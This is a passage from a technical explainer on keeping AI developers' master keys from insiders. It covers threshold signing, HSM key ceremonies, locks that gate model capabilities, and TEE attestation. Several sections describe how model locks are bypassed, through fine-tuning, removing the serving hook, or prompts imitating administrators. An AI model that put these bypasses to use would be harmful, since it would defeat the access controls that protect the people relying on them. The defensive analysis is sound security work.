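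The custodians also need the public key. The powers of 8 modulo 103 form a group that fits the example because they repeat every 17 steps. The custodians publish 8³ = 100, 8⁶ = 9 and 8² = 64. Multiplying these modulo 103 gives 23, which is 8¹¹, the public key for the secret 11.

A dishonest custodian could send values that don't lie on one line, leaving the group with useless shares. To prevent this, each custodian also publishes 8 raised to their slope. Custodian 1 publishes 8² = 64, so custodian 3 can check the value 9 received from custodian 1 by confirming that 8⁹ and 100 · 64³ are equal modulo 103. Both are 76. A custodian who sees the others' public values before publishing could also choose a value that cancels them out, and so control the key. Requiring each custodian to prove that they know the secret behind their public value prevents this.

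As long as one custodian picks a random number and keeps it secret, nobody else can predict the total. The custodians need separate machines with separate administrators, because if all three programs run on one server, that server's administrator can read all three secrets.

### Signing without reassembling the key

If custodians reassembled the key for each signature, the machine they used would become the new target. Threshold signing avoids this. Each custodian computes part of a signature from their share, and the parts combine into one ordinary signature.

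FROST, the protocol that Connolly and colleagues specify, does this for Schnorr signatures. It needs a coordinator to pass messages, but the coordinator holds no secrets. For a group with public key X, signing works as follows.

1. Each participating custodian i picks two random numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and sends the coordinator g^aᵢ and g^bᵢ.
2. The coordinator sends everyone the message m and the full list of these values.
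3. Each custodian hashes the public key, the message, the list and each participant's number to get a binding factor ρᵢ for every participant. They then compute R by multiplying together all the values g^aᵢ · (g^bᵢ)^ρᵢ, and compute e = H(R, X, m).
4. Each custodian uses their share kᵢ and weight λᵢ to compute sᵢ = aᵢ + ρᵢ·bᵢ + λᵢ·kᵢ·e, and returns it.
5. The coordinator adds up the sᵢ to get s. The signature is (R, s).

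In the toy group, suppose custodians 1 and 3 sign, their random parts aᵢ + ρᵢ·bᵢ are 4 and 6, and the hash gives e = 3. Then R = 8¹⁰, which is 93 modulo 103. Custodian 1 returns 4 + 10·16·3 = 484, which is 8 modulo 17. Custodian 3 returns 6 + 8·9·3 = 222, which is 1 modulo 17, so the sum is s = 9. The serving software checks that 8⁹ equals 93 · 23³, and both are 76 modulo 103. This is the same check as for any Schnorr signature, and it doesn't reveal that two people signed.

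The binding factors tie each custodian's random numbers to one message and one list of signers. Without them, a dishonest custodian who took part in many signings at once could combine the pieces into a signature on something the others never approved. Each signing also needs fresh random numbers. Many single-signer schemes safely compute these numbers from the private key and the message. If custodians did the same in FROST, a dishonest one could repeat a signing with different values of their own and, after a few repeats, solve for an honest custodian's share.

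FROST stays secure even if the coordinator and up to t − 1 custodians are dishonest. But it isn't robust, so if any custodian chosen to sign drops out or sends a bad value, the attempt fails. The coordinator can identify who sent a bad value and try again without them.

A split key stops an employee from signing credentials at home, but they can still request signatures from the custodians. If five machines hold the shares and sign whatever the issuing service sends them, an operator of that service can still get a second credential for the hospital. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers check each message rather than sign arbitrary ones. For an AI developer, each machine could require signatures from the hospital's existing key and from two reviewers, and check them against its own copy of the approval records. If all the machines rely on one shared database instead, anyone who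 can edit it can get all of them to sign.

### Threshold tokens and anonymous credentials

An OPRF is even easier to split, because the server only raises a number to a secret power. The client sends its blinded input B to several servers. Server i returns B^kᵢ, and the client raises each reply to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. With B = 64 and the shares from before, server 1 returns 64¹⁶ = 66 and server 3 returns 64⁹ = 8, modulo 103. The client computes 66¹⁰ · 8⁸ = 14, which is 64¹¹, the value one server with the whole key would have returned.

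Splitting the OPRF key closes the main gap in OPAQUE, the password protocol in which an insider with both a customer's record and the OPRF key can test password guesses offline. With the key split three ways and a threshold of two, an insider at one server would have to involve another server in every guess, and that server can count the attempts. A split OPRF is less convenient for access tokens, because checking a token also requires the key, so at least t servers would have to take part each time a customer spent one.

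Coconut, a design from 2018, splits the issuance of anonymous credentials. Each of several authorities has its own shares, xᵢ and yᵢ, of two secret numbers x and y. The hospital hides its secret m in a commitment and sends this to the authorities. Each authority that approves returns a blinded partial credential, which the hospital unblinds to get

σᵢ = h^(xᵢ + yᵢ·m)

where h is a group element that everyone derives from the commitment. The hospital raises any t of these to their weights and multiplies them, which gives σ = h^(x + y·m), a credential under the group's public key. It re-randomises the credential each time it uses it, so the authorities can't recognise it.

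Coconut's authorities don't need to communicate with one another, whereas FROST signers have to exchange values before signing. The serving software needs only the public key to check a Coconut credential. In the ARC and credit-token designs, it needs the issuer's private key. But Coconut relies on pairings, which a large quantum computer would break.

Splitting the issuer also makes it harder for an insider to sign blind tokens for themselves. When several authorities must help issue each token, each can keep its own count of the tokens each customer has received and refuse requests above the limit. The insider then needs either enough dishonest authorities or a fake customer who can pass several separate checks.

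### How much a threshold helps

Suppose five custodians hold shares, any three can use the key, and each has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt. The chance that at least three are corrupt is

10 · 0.05³ · 0.95² + 5 · 0.05⁴ · 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single custodian who holds the whole key. This is a reduction by a factor of about 43.

With a higher threshold, more custodians must cooperate to use the master key, so corrupt custodians are less likely to succeed in misusing it, but absences are more likely to stop work. The last column below assumes that each custodian has an independent 10% chance of being unavailable on a given day.

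| Custodians needed, out of five | Chance that enough are corrupt | Chance that too few are available |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

In the first row, five people each have a full copy of the key, as might happen if a company wanted someone to always be able to sign. This is more than four times as risky as having one custodian.

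Real custodians are rarely independent. If all five work for the developer, a senior executive can tell three of them that an urgent business need justifies a signature. If they all run the same signing program, its supplier can take their shares with one malicious update. If they all live in one country, a court there may be able to compel them. If there is a 1% chance that such an event compromises all five at once, the total risk is about 1.1%, nearly ten times the earlier figure, and adding more custodians of the same sort hardly changes it. Replacing two of them with people from outside the company who use different software would help more, even if each outsider were somewhat less reliable.

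Shares can also leak one at a time over several years. To guard against this, the custodians can refresh them by adding shares of zero. If they add the line 4x to the earlier example, the shares change from 16, 4 and 9 to 3, 12 and 4, but the secret is still 11. A thief who copied one share before the refresh and another after it can't combine them. But two former custodians who both kept their old shares can still recover the key, so it has to be replaced when enough custodians have left.

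Losing shares permanently is worse than their holders being temporarily unavailable, because if three of five shares are lost, the key is lost too. The developer can replace a key that signs credentials by making a new one and having the serving software trust it, though this causes some disruption. If the developer loses a key that encrypts the model's weights, it needs another copy of the model.

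### Hardware, split knowledge and dual control

Many organisations protect master keys with special hardware and strict procedures, either instead of threshold cryptography or alongside it. A hardware security module (HSM) is a tamper-resistant computer that generates keys internally and uses them on request, for example to sign a message. It has no command that reveals a private key in readable form, so an administrator can't copy the key from a disk or a crash dump. Better HSMs also erase their keys if someone opens the case. After the Microsoft theft, the Cyber Safety Review Board recommended HSMs or similar isolated storage, but acknowledged that traditional HSMs may not handle the volume at some providers.

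Anyone who can log in to an HSM can have it sign a false credential, so organisations add two rules: split knowledge, which means that no person knows or holds the whole secret, and dual control, which means that no person can carry out a sensitive action alone. A company can easily have one without the other. If an HSM holds the key and one operator can activate it, nobody knows the secret but one person can misuse it. If two managers must both be present to open a safe that contains the key printed on paper, the company has dual control over the safe, but either manager could photograph the paper and later use the key alone.

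HSMs usually enforce dual control with smartcards. The device stays locked until, say, three of seven cardholders have inserted their cards. The key also needs a backup, because it would be lost if the only device holding it failed. Backups need split knowledge as well, so the HSM exports the key in encrypted form, and several people hold shares of the key that decrypts it.

### The key ceremony for the internet's root key

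The best public model for splitting a master key is the key at the top of the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Since 2010, a chain of signatures starting with this key has let computers check the answers they get from DNS. ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates internet names, manages the key through its IANA service, and the company Verisign manages the keys that this top key signs.

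IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven crypto officers to activate the HSM. These officers come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN, its operating subsidiary or Verisign. Seven other outsiders hold shares of the storage key, which encrypts the backups, and any five of them can rebuild the key. Under the policy, no single person or organisation may ever hold the complete storage key.

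IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) also divides physical access. The ceremony administrator can't enter the ceremony room without an internal witness. One employee knows the combination of the safe that holds the HSMs, and a different employee knows the combination of the safe that holds the officers' smartcards. Inside the second safe, each officer's cards are in a deposit box that opens only with both the officer's key and the administrator's guard key.

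To create a new root key, the participants follow a written script.

1. IANA's security staff prepare the script and arrange for the officers and witnesses to attend.
2. The administrator, a witness and the two employees with the combinations open the safes. The officers unlock their boxes and take out their cards, and the staff bring the HSMs and the cards into the ceremony room. The cards and stored equipment are in numbered, tamper-evident bags.
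3. Three officers insert their cards one at a time, which activates the first HSM. They have to stay for as long as it is active.
4. The HSM generates the key pair. The administrator announces the public key's fingerprint, a short hash, to the witnesses.
5. The HSM exports the public key. It also exports the private key, encrypted with the storage key, onto two backup devices for each secure facility.
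6. The team deactivates the first HSM and restores the new key to the site's other HSMs from the backup.
7. The team seals the backups in signed bags. Staff couriers carry one set to the other facility, preferably travelling separately, and check the seals on arrival. If anyone loses track of a package on the way, IANA treats the key as compromised and never uses it.
8. At a second ceremony, staff and officers at the other facility load the key into their own HSMs.

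IANA may put the key into use only after the backups have safely reached every facility. About every three months it holds another ceremony to sign Verisign's current keys. The participants can verify Verisign's signing request by having someone they know from the company read its hash aloud, in person or over a loudspeaker phone. Alternatively, the signer can check a chain of signatures leading back to the previous request. The officers then activate the HSM, which signs a set of keys for each of nine ten-day periods. Each signature is valid for 21 days, so the periods of validity overlap. Verisign can then work for a whole quarter without the root key.

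The officers' cards give weaker protection than they seem to, because they never leave the facility between ceremonies and the IANA policy publishes their shared PIN, 11223344. A group of employees who could open both safes and force three deposit boxes would probably have all they needed to use the HSM. The officers' keys mainly ensure that such a group would leave broken locks and torn bags behind. The outsiders with backup shares give stronger protection because they keep their shares elsewhere.

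A drawback of relying on independent outsiders is that the crypto officers and shareholders have no contractual duty to attend, as the IANA procedure states. During the COVID-19 pandemic, IANA had to hold ceremonies with remote participants, and in April 2020 it revised its emergency policy. If it has good reason to doubt that later ceremonies can go ahead, it may sign further into the future and lock the extra signatures away until Verisign needs them, provided that executives at both organizations agree.

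Hardware can cause delays too. IANA made a replacement root key in 2023 but retired it because support for the HSMs that held it had ended. Its successor, made in 2024, took over on 11 October 2026. The switch went as planned, although there were reports of problems on some systems, and IANA is due to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027 (JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026)). Replacing this key takes years because the new one has to be installed on computers all over the world. An AI developer runs its own serving software, so it could replace a master key in days.

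### Adapting the ceremony to AI keys

A ceremony suits a key that its owners need four times a year, but an AI developer may approve customers every day and can't assemble three outsiders and open two safes each time. The developer could instead keep a root key under ceremony rules and use it each quarter to sign a new issuing key, which signs the customers' credentials. An insider who stole the issuing key could then use it only until the quarter ended.

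But the issuing key signs duplicates, so an operator who gets one false request signed doesn't need the root key. The developer therefore has to protect the issuing key as well, ideally by splitting it among machines that check each request automatically. The ceremony is then useful mainly for setting up and replacing those machines.

Weight keys suit the ceremony better in one respect, because a developer encrypts a new model only occasionally. But the server needs the whole weight key in memory to decrypt the model, so splitting protects the key only in storage and in transit. Some systems rebuild a decryption key only inside verified software, as *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) proposes for encrypted AI requests. Splitting a capability key has a similar limit, because someone eventually has to give the model the complete secret.

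### Auditing a ceremony

IANA publishes its ceremony scripts, logs and photographs (*DNSSEC Information*). The crypto officers also attend as witnesses and report publicly on what they saw (*Trusted Community Representative Roles*). IANA (2026) reported that outside auditors had completed their sixteenth consecutive audit of the root key, for the period ending 30 November 2025, without finding an exception.

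An auditor can use such a record to check that the required people were present, that they followed the script, and that the numbers on the bags and devices match the earlier logs. They can compare the requests the HSM signed with those the script allowed. They can also compare the fingerprint the witnesses heard with the public key now in use, to confirm that nobody substituted another key afterwards.

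The record can't show what happened inside the HSM. If the manufacturer or someone in its supply chain made the random number generator predictable, the ceremony would look the same and the fingerprint would seem just as random. Some HSMs can sign a statement that they generated a key and will not export it unencrypted, but the auditor then has to trust the manufacturer's signature. Distributed key generation on devices from different makers is safer here, because one good generator is enough to make the combined key unpredictable.

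An auditor also cannot prove that no other copy of the key exists. Intact seals and complete logs make a copy less likely, but a skilled insider may be able to open and reseal a bag, and an encrypted backup looks the same after someone has copied it. Sixteen clean audits show that IANA follows its procedures reliably, but they are much weaker evidence that several trusted people could not agree to break those procedures, because they would try to leave the records in order.

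For an AI developer, the record would also leave out the serving software. An engineer could create a second master key on a laptop and add its public half to the list of keys that the serving software trusts. Every credential signed with the second key would then work, even though no ceremony had produced that key. To prevent this, the developer would need dual control over changes to the serving software too.

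## Keys that unlock capabilities inside a model

Even well-guarded credentials protect a model only while the software around it checks them. A capability key builds the restriction into the model itself, so it still applies when someone runs the weights without that software.

Most designers of keys that unlock a model's capabilities want to stop customers and thieves from using the model without permission. With such a key, a developer could publish the weights, or let a hospital run the model on its own machines, and still decide who gets help with virology. If the threat is the developer's own staff, the important difference between designs is who has to know the secret for the key to work.

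The simplest secret is a password in the prompt. *SudoLM* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes language models trained to give restricted knowledge only to users who supply an assigned "SUDO key". Anyone who can read the training examples or a log of prompts can learn the password, because it has to appear in both. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) points out that fine-tuning, which means further training on a modest number of examples, can also restore the locked behaviour without the password.

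### Tiered Language Models

El Feghali and colleagues instead hide the secret in the order of the weights. In their Tiered Language Models, the key is a list of pairs of components to swap between layers. These components contain about 5% of the model's parameters and are either attention heads, which determine what earlier text the model draws on, or single neurons. Swapping them changes the model's calculation because order matters, just as adding 3 to 5 and then doubling gives 16, but doubling 5 and then adding 3 gives 13. The model works as an ordinary public model until the swaps are made, which add the restricted abilities.

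If the model has N positions and the key makes k swaps, the number of possible keys is

N! / ((N − 2k)! · 2^k · k!)

With six positions and two swaps, there are 45 possible keys. The smaller of the paper's two models has 180 million parameters, and its key swaps 2 pairs of attention heads and 878 pairs of neurons. Identifying one of this model's possible keys takes about 48,000 bits, or 6 kilobytes.

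A developer can't add this lock to a finished model. When El Feghali and colleagues randomly swapped 5% of the parameters of an existing model, Qwen-3-8B, its score on a test of general knowledge fell from 74.7% to 50.8%. The developer has to train the model to work in both orders from the start, which takes two stages.

| Stage | Text | Weights that the key moves | All other weights |
|---|---|---|---|
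| Pretraining | Public | Learn from the keyed model's errors only | Learn from both models' errors |
| Fine-tuning | Private, plus some public text | Learn the restricted abilities | Frozen |

Let θ be the weights in their public order and K(θ) the same weights after the swaps. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. The gradient, ∇ loss, gives the direction in which to adjust them. In pretraining, the weights that the key moves follow

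∇ loss(K(θ))

and all the others follow

½ ∇ loss(θ) + ½ ∇ loss(K(θ))

The public model's errors never adjust the movable weights, so the public model comes to rely on the others, and later changes to the movable weights do it little harm. In fine-tuning, the developer adjusts only the movable weights, mainly to minimise

loss(K(θ)) on private text + 0.1 · D

where D measures how far the public model's predictions on public text have drifted since pretraining.

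The experiments used harmless stand-ins for dangerous abilities. In one, the team made up biographies of 400 people and taught them to the 180-million-parameter model in its keyed order. The model recalled all 400 perfectly with the key and none without it. In another, a 650-million-parameter model learned to follow instructions. It eventually won more than 85% of comparisons judged by another AI model when it had the key, and about 15% when it didn't.

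El Feghali and colleagues then simulated an attacker who had all the weights and half the biographies. After 100 passes of fine-tuning, the attacker's model had memorised that half but did no better on the other half than a model that had never contained it. An attacker who knew part of the key also recovered almost nothing unless they knew more than 90% of it.

These results are much better than those for prompt passwords, but the paper tested only small models and a few kinds of attack, and it doesn't prove the method secure. It also found that the sizes of the weights partly reveal which ones the key moves, though not how it pairs them. Pretraining takes only about 5% more computation if the developer trains the keyed order once every 20 steps.

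### Why the trainer has to know the key

To calculate loss(K(θ)), the training program has to use the key K to put the weights in their keyed order, then run the model. It therefore needs the key at every keyed step, which means all 45,776 steps of the smaller model's pretraining, or about 2,300 if it trains the keyed order at every 20th step. It also needs the key throughout fine-tuning. Pretraining the larger model took about three and a half days on eight processors, and anyone who could read the training program's memory during that time could have copied the key. The developer also knows the key because it generates it.

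An engineer who missed the key during training could work it out later. The swaps move weights without changing their values, so anyone who has the weights in both orders can match them to find the swapped pairs. The paper's software rearranges the weights in memory when someone applies the key, so a copy of a server's memory would be enough. Saved copies of the model from before and after fine-tuning also show exactly which weights the key moves, because all the others are frozen. An engineer who has the weights in their keyed order doesn't need the key.

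The paper shows that one model can have several nested tiers, each with its own key, but it offers no way to give customers in the same tier different keys. If one customer leaks a tier's key, the developer can't cancel it for weights already published.

### Customer keys derived from a master key

*A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes KeyObf, a scheme for protecting models that run on customers' own devices. KeyObf gives each customer a different key.

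1. The model's owner multiplies the weights of one layer by a random factor, say 0.25. To correct for this, a later layer has to multiply its values by 4.
2. The owner splits the correction into two factors, 0.2 and 20, whose product is 4. It stores 0.2 in the model and leaves out 20, which is called the key factor. It does the same at several other places in the model.
3. The owner doesn't choose the key factors freely but computes them from a master key MK with HMAC, a standard keyed hash.
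4. The owner computes each customer's key from the same master key:

   UK = HMAC(MK, salt, "userkey", customer's identifier)

The salt is a random value that differs for each model. The owner encrypts the list of key factors with UK, then sends the customer the encrypted list, along with UK over a secure channel. The customer's software decrypts the list and uses it to correct the model's calculations.

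KeyObf has an advantage over a simple check in the software. When Song and colleagues bypassed the credential check, the model gave useless answers because it still lacked the key factors. A version without key factors worked normally after the same bypass. Across six image classifiers, average accuracy for authorised users was 71.38%, compared with 71.39% for the original models. Average running time rose from 209 to 391 milliseconds, but the key factors added only about 1 millisecond, and other methods of disguising the model added the rest.

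A key with more factors is much harder to guess. An attacker who could test guesses on 100 labelled images recovered nearly all of one model's accuracy within 2,000 attempts when the key had 10 factors, but the same attack failed when it had 88 or more.

KeyObf offers no protection from the owner, whom Song and colleagues assume to be "a fully trusted party". They argue that the owner has the strongest incentive to protect the model. This is probably true of a company, but an employee who can sell access has a different incentive. Anyone with the master key can compute any customer's key from the customer's identifier, which is the same escrow problem as in identity-based encryption. They can also issue a working credential to a made-up customer.

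Customers could instead generate their own key pairs, and the owner could encrypt the key factors with the customers' public keys. The owner would then not know the private keys, but this would achieve little. Every private key unlocks the same list of key factors, which an insider with the master key can compute directly, and an insider with the original model doesn't need the list.

Some designs make the key part of the trained model. In *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), the key to a system called ADALOC lists the positions and true values of a small set of important weights, which the owner sets to zero in the copy it distributes. Wang and colleagues note that this isn't a key in the cryptographic sense. Without it, a classifier with 100 categories was right 1.02% of the time, about the same as guessing. When the owner updates the model, it changes only the weights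 in the key, so the rest of the model stays locked and customers don't have to download it again. But an owner that trains the model in the ordinary way can't avoid knowing the key, because training produces it.

### K-OTG

Other designs rely on a secret in the serving software. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (Khan, 2025) combines such a secret with a password in the prompt. The developer first fine-tunes the model on two versions of each example. One begins with a key for a role, such as coding or maths, and ends with the right answer. The other has no key and ends with a marker meaning "blocked".

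The second part of the lock scrambles the model's hidden state, the list of numbers its final layer uses to choose the next piece of text. Just before that layer runs, a small program called a hook shuffles the numbers, flips some of their signs and applies three mirror reflections. For example, shuffling a hidden state of only two numbers, (3, 4), gives (4, 3), and flipping a sign then gives (−4, 3). The final layer can't produce sensible text from the scrambled numbers. If the request has the right key, the hook undoes the scrambling by applying the inverse steps in reverse order. The hook derives the scrambling from a secret on the server, the role and a fresh random number, so the scrambling differs for each request.

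Khan tested K-OTG on two small language models with three roles. The right key produced a suitable answer for 91% to 96% of prompts, while a key for a different role did so for at most 10%. The hook made the models about 40% slower, though better code would probably reduce the slowdown. Most benchmarks used only about 20 examples, so they only roughly measure how much the lock harms the models' answers. One model solved 94% of maths problems before Khan modified it and 67% afterwards with its key, while the other improved slightly.

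The developer writes the role keys into the training data, and all customers with the same role use the same key. Khan recommends that a trusted service layer assign the role instead. The customer then needs no key, and whoever controls that layer decides which capabilities each customer gets.

Khan also assumes that "the hook is present and cannot be bypassed in the serving stack", which excludes an engineer who can change the serving software. That engineer could remove the hook or make it treat every request as authorised. In normal service, the software returns the "blocked" marker for a request without a key and doesn't run the model, so the restriction depends on an ordinary software check that one edit can remove. The engineer would still have to overcome the model's training to block these requests, but could do so by reading the role key in the training data or fine-tuning the model.

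### Locks without a secret

*Policy-Masked Private Experts* (Huang and Singh, 2026) describes a method that uses no secret. It applies to mixture-of-experts models, in which some layers contain many small networks, called experts. A router scores the experts and sends each piece of text to the few that score highest. Huang and Singh add a set of private experts to an existing model, train them on the restricted task, and leave the rest of the model unchanged.

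An authorisation bit determines which experts the router can choose. The bit comes from the developer's account system, never from the prompt. Suppose two public experts score 3 and 1, two private experts score 5 and 2, and the router picks the expert with the highest score. If the bit is 0, the software adds −∞ to the private scores, so the router picks the public expert that scored 3. If the bit is 1, the software adds −∞ to the public scores instead, and the router picks the private expert that scored 5. If the bit is missing or malformed, the software treats it as 0.

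Huang and Singh tried to get past this in 64 scenarios, including prompts that imitated an administrator, malformed permissions, and batches that mixed authorised and unauthorised requests. No private expert ran in 96 events where the software should have denied access. A prompt can't change the bit, so this is mainly evidence that the code has no obvious bugs. Such tests are still useful. When the team put a similar switch on an adapter (a small set of add-on weights), parts of the adapter ran 1,225 times while the switch was supposed to be off.

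The restricted abilities in these tests were skills in using software tools. The private experts raised a Qwen model's success rate from 51% to 72% on one benchmark but made almost no difference on another. Huang and Singh claim only that the private experts don't run without permission, not that the public experts lack the restricted abilities.

There is no secret for insiders to steal, but they can still change the bit. The threat model assumes that an attacker "cannot modify the trusted policy object, model weights, inference binary, or host". An operator who can edit account permissions can set the bit to 1 for their own account, and an engineer who can change the serving software can set it for any request. The system records which experts each request used, and this record could expose such an insider unless they can also alter it.

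*LOCKET* (He, Duddu and Asokan, 2025) also rejects secret credentials, because customers can guess, extract or share them. In this system, the provider identifies the customer and attaches adapters that make the model refuse any feature the customer hasn't paid for. The model refused all ordinary requests for locked features, and at most 5% of attempts to trick it succeeded. But the underlying model is unlocked, so the provider's engineers can get every feature by not attaching the adapters.

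### No known scheme hides the key from the developer

Two searches of the preprint literature found no scheme in which the developer doesn't know, or can't compute, the secret that unlocks its model. The searches didn't cover the wider web, so such a scheme may exist. One likely reason they found none is that researchers in this field mostly want to help owners control their models. Even that work is at an early stage. *IP Protection in the Era of Visual Generative AI* (2026), a survey, describes locking image-generating models as a small field, much less developed than methods for proving who owns a stolen model. An earlier scheme, *IDEA* (2024), gives each user a personal key to hide in the images they submit, and the owner can extract it with a private tool.

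The closest design is in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025), which attaches a signature checker to an image classifier. The user signs the submitted images with a private key, and the checker needs only the public key. If the signature is valid, the user gets the classifier's real answer. Otherwise the checker replaces it with a wrong one. On a benchmark with ten categories, accuracy was 92% with the right key and 10% without it.

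In principle, the developer never needs the private key. But in the published protocol, the user sends it along with the images, and the system makes the signature. The private key therefore reaches the server in readable form, like an ordinary API key. Signing on the user's own device would fix this without changing the checker.

A harder problem is that the checker is separate from the classifier. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) explain in *OML* that if software runs a model only after verifying a signature, anyone who has the software and the weights can find the check and delete it. This is why the methods of Ngo and colleagues work only against people who can't see inside the model, a limitation they acknowledge.

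Cheng and colleagues would prefer to build the check so deeply into the model's calculations that removing it ruins the model. They prove this is possible if indistinguishability obfuscation, a very strong form of program scrambling, works for the model, but nobody can yet apply it to a large language model. Another option is to run the model on encrypted data, which they estimate often takes 1,000 to 100,000 times as much computation. Their framework wouldn't restrain the developer's staff in any case, because the owner's secret key produces the permission for every request.

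### How a developer could hide a capability key from its staff

A developer could try creating the key inside protected hardware, encrypting it for each holder, or replacing it with a signature. Nobody appears to have tested any of these approaches on a capability key, so the following analysis is inference from the published designs.

A developer could keep a Tiered Language Model's key secret from all its staff by using processors with a protected mode that hides a program's memory from the machine's administrators. A program running in this mode would pick a random 256-bit seed, expand it into a list of swaps, and then train the model. It would release the weights only in their public order and never release the seed unencrypted.

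The whole training run would have to take place in this mode. If the developer protected only the keyed steps to save money, staff could compare the weights before and after each one and easily spot those that the key moves, because they are trained only at those steps. Saved copies of the model would also have to stay encrypted. This might be feasible for a small model, but the largest models train on many thousands of processors, and protecting them all would be a major engineering project.

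Staff would also need to test the restricted abilities before release. The protected program could answer their questions without revealing the key, and record what they asked. This would give staff some access to the restricted abilities, but only under supervision.

The training data is a more serious problem. El Feghali and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary model on the same Spanish text as a keyed one, and the two were about equally good at Spanish. So an employee who had the virology data and the public weights could probably train an unlocked copy without learning the key. To prevent this, the developer would have to keep the data from its staff too, which is difficult because somebody has to collect and check it.

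Once the key exists, the protected program has to deliver it to the approved holders. It could encrypt the seed with each holder's public key. An operator could try to add their own public key to the approved list, so the program would have to require several people to approve each addition.

Encryption also doesn't protect the seed after it arrives. If 40 organisations hold the same seed and each has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is

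1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

A leaked copy of the seed wouldn't show which organisation it came from, and the developer couldn't cancel it. The risk would be lower if the seed went only to verified software on each holder's machines, where the holder's own staff couldn't read it either.

If the developer hosts the model, a signature is simpler. A language model can't reliably verify signatures, but Huang and Singh's design needs only one bit, which ordinary software can compute:

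bit = Verify(pk, request, s)

The hospital signs each request on its own hardware, so the developer's staff have no secret to steal. The private experts run only if the signature is valid. An auditor could compare the record of which experts ran with the signed requests. If the private experts ran without a matching signed request, someone bypassed the check.

An operator could still register a second public key for the hospital, and an engineer could set the bit to 1 and delete the record. Signatures on ordinary requests have the same weaknesses. A capability key inside the model wouldn't remove them, because the developer's staff can usually get an unlocked copy. For a hosted model, a signature therefore seems clearly better than a capability key.

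The case for a capability key is stronger when the hospital runs the model itself, because its administrators could then delete a signature check and use the private experts freely. They would still need the key to unlock the restricted abilities of a Tiered Language Model.

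## Releasing keys only to verified software

A server that runs an encrypted model has to hold the key that decrypts the weights, and a gateway may store a customer's API key. Whoever administers either machine can normally read everything in its memory. Keeping these keys from the administrator requires a processor that can run a program while preventing the rest of the machine from reading that program's memory.

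A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a processor mode that encrypts a program's memory with a key that stays inside the chip and blocks every other program, including the operating system, from reading that memory. It also disables the debugging tools that an administrator could use to pause and inspect the program. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system). Nvidia's recent AI processors have a similar mode.

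Isolation alone doesn't protect a key, because an administrator could start a different program in the TEE that prints any key it receives. Whoever sends the key therefore needs to know which program is running. They can learn this through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement identifying the program.

### From measurement to key

The program first needs a measurement, which is a hash of all the software in the environment. The hardware computes it as each component loads:

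M₀ = 0

Mᵢ = H(Mᵢ₋₁, component i)

Here is a toy version with an insecure hash, which multiplies the running value by 10, adds the next component's number and keeps the remainder after division by 97. If the components are 12, 30 and 7, the running values are 12, 53 and 52, so the measurement is 52. If an engineer changes the middle component from 30 to 31, the measurement becomes 62. With a real hash, nobody can find a different set of components that gives the same result.

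The release of a key k then takes five steps.

1. The program in the TEE generates a temporary key pair, skₑ and pkₑ, in protected memory. It contacts the key service that holds k, which replies with a fresh random number N.
2. The processor builds a report and signs it with a key unique to the chip:

   A = (M, firmware version, N, H(pkₑ))

   s = Sign(sk_chip, A)

3. The key service checks the signature and a chain of certificates that leads from the chip to its manufacturer. It also checks that N is the number it just sent.
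4. It compares M with a list of approved measurements, and the firmware version with the oldest one it accepts.
5. If everything matches, it sends c = Enc(pkₑ, k). The program computes k = Dec(skₑ, c).

The random number stops an administrator from replaying a report the machine produced before someone tampered with the machine. Without the hash of pkₑ, the administrator could pass on a genuine report along with their own public key, and the key service would encrypt k for the administrator.

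If the model runs on a separate AI processor, that processor must also supply evidence. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the verifier refuses the request if the evidence is old, the firmware or software is unexpected, a security feature is off, or the AI processor is in an unapproved state.

### Following a weight key

Suppose the developer lets the hospital run the biology model on the hospital's own server. The developer encrypts the weights with k and gives k to a key service, along with the measurement of an approved serving program. The hospital downloads the encrypted weights, which it can store on an ordinary disk, and starts the serving program in a TEE. The hospital can read the program file, so the file contains no secrets. The running program obtains k by the steps above, decrypts the weights in protected memory, re-encrypts them before sending them to the AI processor,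 and starts answering questions. The hospital's administrator can switch the server off or delete the files, but can't read k or the weights.

The same arrangement makes the credential check much harder to bypass in the developer's own data centre. If an engineer deletes the check from the serving software, the software's measurement changes, so the key service withholds the weight key and the altered program cannot run the model.

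*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the AI security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), describes a design of this kind and how it can fail. Its security depends heavily on where the key service runs. The most convenient choice is the developer's account with the cloud provider that hosts the model. But an attacker who takes over that account's administrator login can find the encrypted weights, change the key service's policy to give themselves access, and decrypt the weights. The cloud provider could also bypass the policy, because it runs the key service's hardware.

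If the developer runs the key service on its own machine, the cloud provider no longer has this power. The developer then has to protect the keys and check attestation reports correctly, and both are demanding engineering tasks. This option does little to keep the keys from the developer's own staff, since someone on that staff administers the machine.

The strictest choice is to run the key service inside a TEE as well, so that k is generated there and never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, effectively requires this at its two highest security levels, which are meant for models that state-backed thieves would want. This is awkward in practice because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so the key service has to keep its keys in encrypted memory and run continuously.

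Old software is another danger. If the developer releases version 2 of the serving program to fix a flaw in version 1, but leaves version 1 on the approved list, an insider can start version 1, exploit the flaw and take the key. The list must also exclude programs running in debug mode, because an administrator can look inside them. For especially dangerous models, the paper suggests keeping the key service disconnected except when a server needs to load the weights. It also recommends logging every decryption.

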